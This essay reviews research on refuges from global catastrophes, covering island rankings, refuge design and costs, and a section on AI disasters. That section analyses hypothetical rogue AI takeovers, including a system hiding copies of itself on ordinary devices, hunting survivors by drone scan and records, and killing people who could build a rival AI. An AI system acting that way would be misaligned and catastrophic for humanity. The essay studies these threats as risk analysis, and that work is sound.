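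Public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have tried to rank islands as refuges. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020) compared 20 island states with populations above 250,000. *Optimizing Island Refuges against Global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71 and New Zealand 0.64, and Iceland also did well.

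Baum and Adams list estimated COVID-19 deaths up to January 2022 for the ten islands that scored best. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had 1 to 18 deaths per 100,000 people, while the other seven had 56 to 340. This supports the choice of the top three, but it is not an independent test, because Boyd and Wilson had already looked at how islands fared in the first months of the pandemic.

A refuge needs different strengths for different disasters. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, suggest that some southern islands might survive a nuclear winter and help restart civilisation if they could cope with the knock-on effects. Jehn and colleagues, whose review includes cyberattacks and the loss of infrastructure, found no place resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia was resilient to the widest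 range, but it would still need continued trade. They based this comparison largely on how often the literature mentioned each country or its strengths, and they present it as an illustration, not a firm ranking.

A high score also doesn't mean that residents consent. Boyd and Wilson note that researchers still need to find out how islanders feel about their island being chosen as a refuge for humanity. Residents may reasonably object if the plan is to turn away desperate people at the harbour.

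### Designing a refuge from scratch

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list ten qualities of a successful refuge:

- isolation from the catastrophe
- secrecy
- self-sufficiency
- a permanent population
- access for people who are not yet inside
- conditions that make people want to live there
- a pleasant life for those who do
- a way to monitor the outside world
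- enough people to found a new population
- seeds, tools, libraries and other resources for rebuilding.

One proposed ideal for refuges is "surface independence", meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Some other qualities wanted in a refuge conflict with this. A door that latecomers can find is harder to keep secret, and an aerial for monitoring the outside world is a link to the surface.

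By a rough calculation, 150 people in a refuge would eat about 900 tonnes of dry food in 30 years, which would fit in a large warehouse, although much of it would spoil. Growing food indoors takes far more energy than storing it. If crops under lamps turn 1% of the electricity into food energy, feeding 150 people would take about 1.5 megawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Baum and colleagues suggest making food chemically, which is more efficient but perhaps less pleasant to eat, and carrying heat away through pipes, groundwater or ice.

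Jebari proposes refuges that would each house about 150 people aged 18 to 40, chosen at random as for jury duty and replaced about once a year. They would spend a few weeks in quarantine before entering. A small nuclear reactor would power farms and fish tanks for decades, and the occupants could seal the door from inside. Jebari compares the cost to that of a nuclear submarine, about $2 billion, but says it could be ten times as much. Even the lower figure is more than sixty times the $30 million cost of ALLFED's plan.

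Jebari also wants the location to be a state secret, which is hard to reconcile with a random draft, because after ten years about 1,500 former residents would know where the refuge was. Longer stays would reduce that number, but isolation is hard on people. In Biosphere 2, a sealed research habitat, the crew suffered from low oxygen, limited food, depression and factional disputes.

Hanson suggests testing refuges by isolating people near them for long periods to see whether those people can return to a simple, sustainable way of life. Failure would be a strong reason not to build more, and success would at least show that occupants would have a chance after a disaster that left the land usable.

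### AI disasters in which a refuge might help

The table sorts AI scenarios by Beckstead's conditions. Its entries are judgements.

| Scenario | Would a refuge survive? | Would its people be needed? | Most useful kind of refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic engineered with AI help | Probably, if already occupied and sealed | Only if the disease reached nearly everyone else | Islands and permanently staffed shelters |
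| Collapse after people shut down networks or power | Probably | Rarely, though their skills and equipment could speed recovery | Towns and islands with their own food and clean computers |
| Takeover by a system that ignores remote people | Perhaps, while the environment stays habitable | Perhaps for survival, but probably not for regaining control | Scattered, self-sufficient communities |
| Takeover by a system that hunts survivors | Probably not for long | Yes, but they would have little chance to act | None is convincing |

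An engineered pandemic is the strongest argument for a refuge. Boyd and colleagues warn that AI may make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and an attacker could design one to spread before anyone feels ill. People who fled to a refuge after hearing of the outbreak might bring the disease with them, so some people would have to be living there already.

Rotating the crew could let a disease into the refuge, though. Suppose that a disease can spread unnoticed for 60 days, that new occupants spend 21 days in quarantine, and that the refuge changes its whole crew on one day a year. The new crew could be carrying the disease if the outbreak began between 21 and 60 days before they entered the refuge, a window of 39 days, or about 11% of the year. An attacker who knew the changeover date could release the disease in that window. A quarantine of more than 60 days would prevent this, at least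 if the disease became noticeable in that time.

Humanity would probably not need a sealed refuge to survive a deliberate shutdown of networks or power. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers extinction fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, because about 800,000 would remain. Most shutdowns would leave far more survivors than that, and they would need food and power sooner than help from 150 people in a refuge.

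If a rogue AI system had hidden pieces of itself on ordinary devices, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, people would need machines and software from before the outbreak to rebuild safely. A refuge could still help by storing these, but an unoccupied locked store could do the same for much less money.

### Whether a takeover would leave survivors

There are decent arguments that some people would survive a takeover. An AI system could control the world's industry and armies without killing everyone, and the last few thousand people in remote places would be the hardest to find and the least able to interfere. The system might also have a small preference for leaving people alone, and it could give up very little by sparing a few islands. Even a system that set out to kill most of humanity might stop once it was no longer under threat.

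The arguments on the other side are at least as strong. Any survivors with technical knowledge could eventually build another AI system, which would give the first one a reason to kill them. It could also kill them unintentionally, by covering farmland with factories or releasing enough heat to make the planet unliveable. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that extinction would take something historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, and an AI takeover would be unprecedented.

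If the system did search, hiding would be difficult. If it had 10,000 drones that could each scan 100 square kilometres an hour for heat or movement, it could cover all the land on Earth in about six days. A deep refuge might escape one scan, but it has to release its heat somewhere. The system might not even need to scan, since construction contracts, satellite pictures and the phone records of former residents could reveal the site. A refuge absent from all digital records would be safer, but building one for 150 people would be hard.

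Submarines are harder to find than buildings because they move and a search of the land would miss them. But they would have to surface for food within months, probably at a port the system controlled.

### Recovering while the system is still there

People who survived a takeover might have to wait for the AI system to fail. This is not absurd. A system that seized power too early could depend on chip factories it did not know how to maintain, or damage itself in a fight with another AI. If it had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, a refuge with supplies for 30 years would have about a 26% chance of outlasting it:

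1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the figure falls to about 3%. The yearly chance would probably shrink as the system built spare parts and backups, so most of the total chance falls in the first few years. That favours simple shelters that many people could reach quickly over a few expensive ones that last for decades.

Rebuilding before the system failed would be much harder than hiding. Fields, smoke, electric light and radio would give the survivors away, and a growing population would need more of each. Even if the system left a few hundred farmers alone, it might not tolerate a town with a chip laboratory. The survivors could keep the species going, perhaps for a very long time, without regaining control of their future. By the standard Cappelen and colleagues use in *AI Survival Stories*, that would still count as destruction.

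A refuge could also make a takeover slightly more likely. If the people who run AI companies had places in a good shelter, they might be more willing to take risks with everyone else's lives. Choosing occupants at random, as Jebari proposes, would remove most of that incentive, but a private shelter that sells places to the rich would not.
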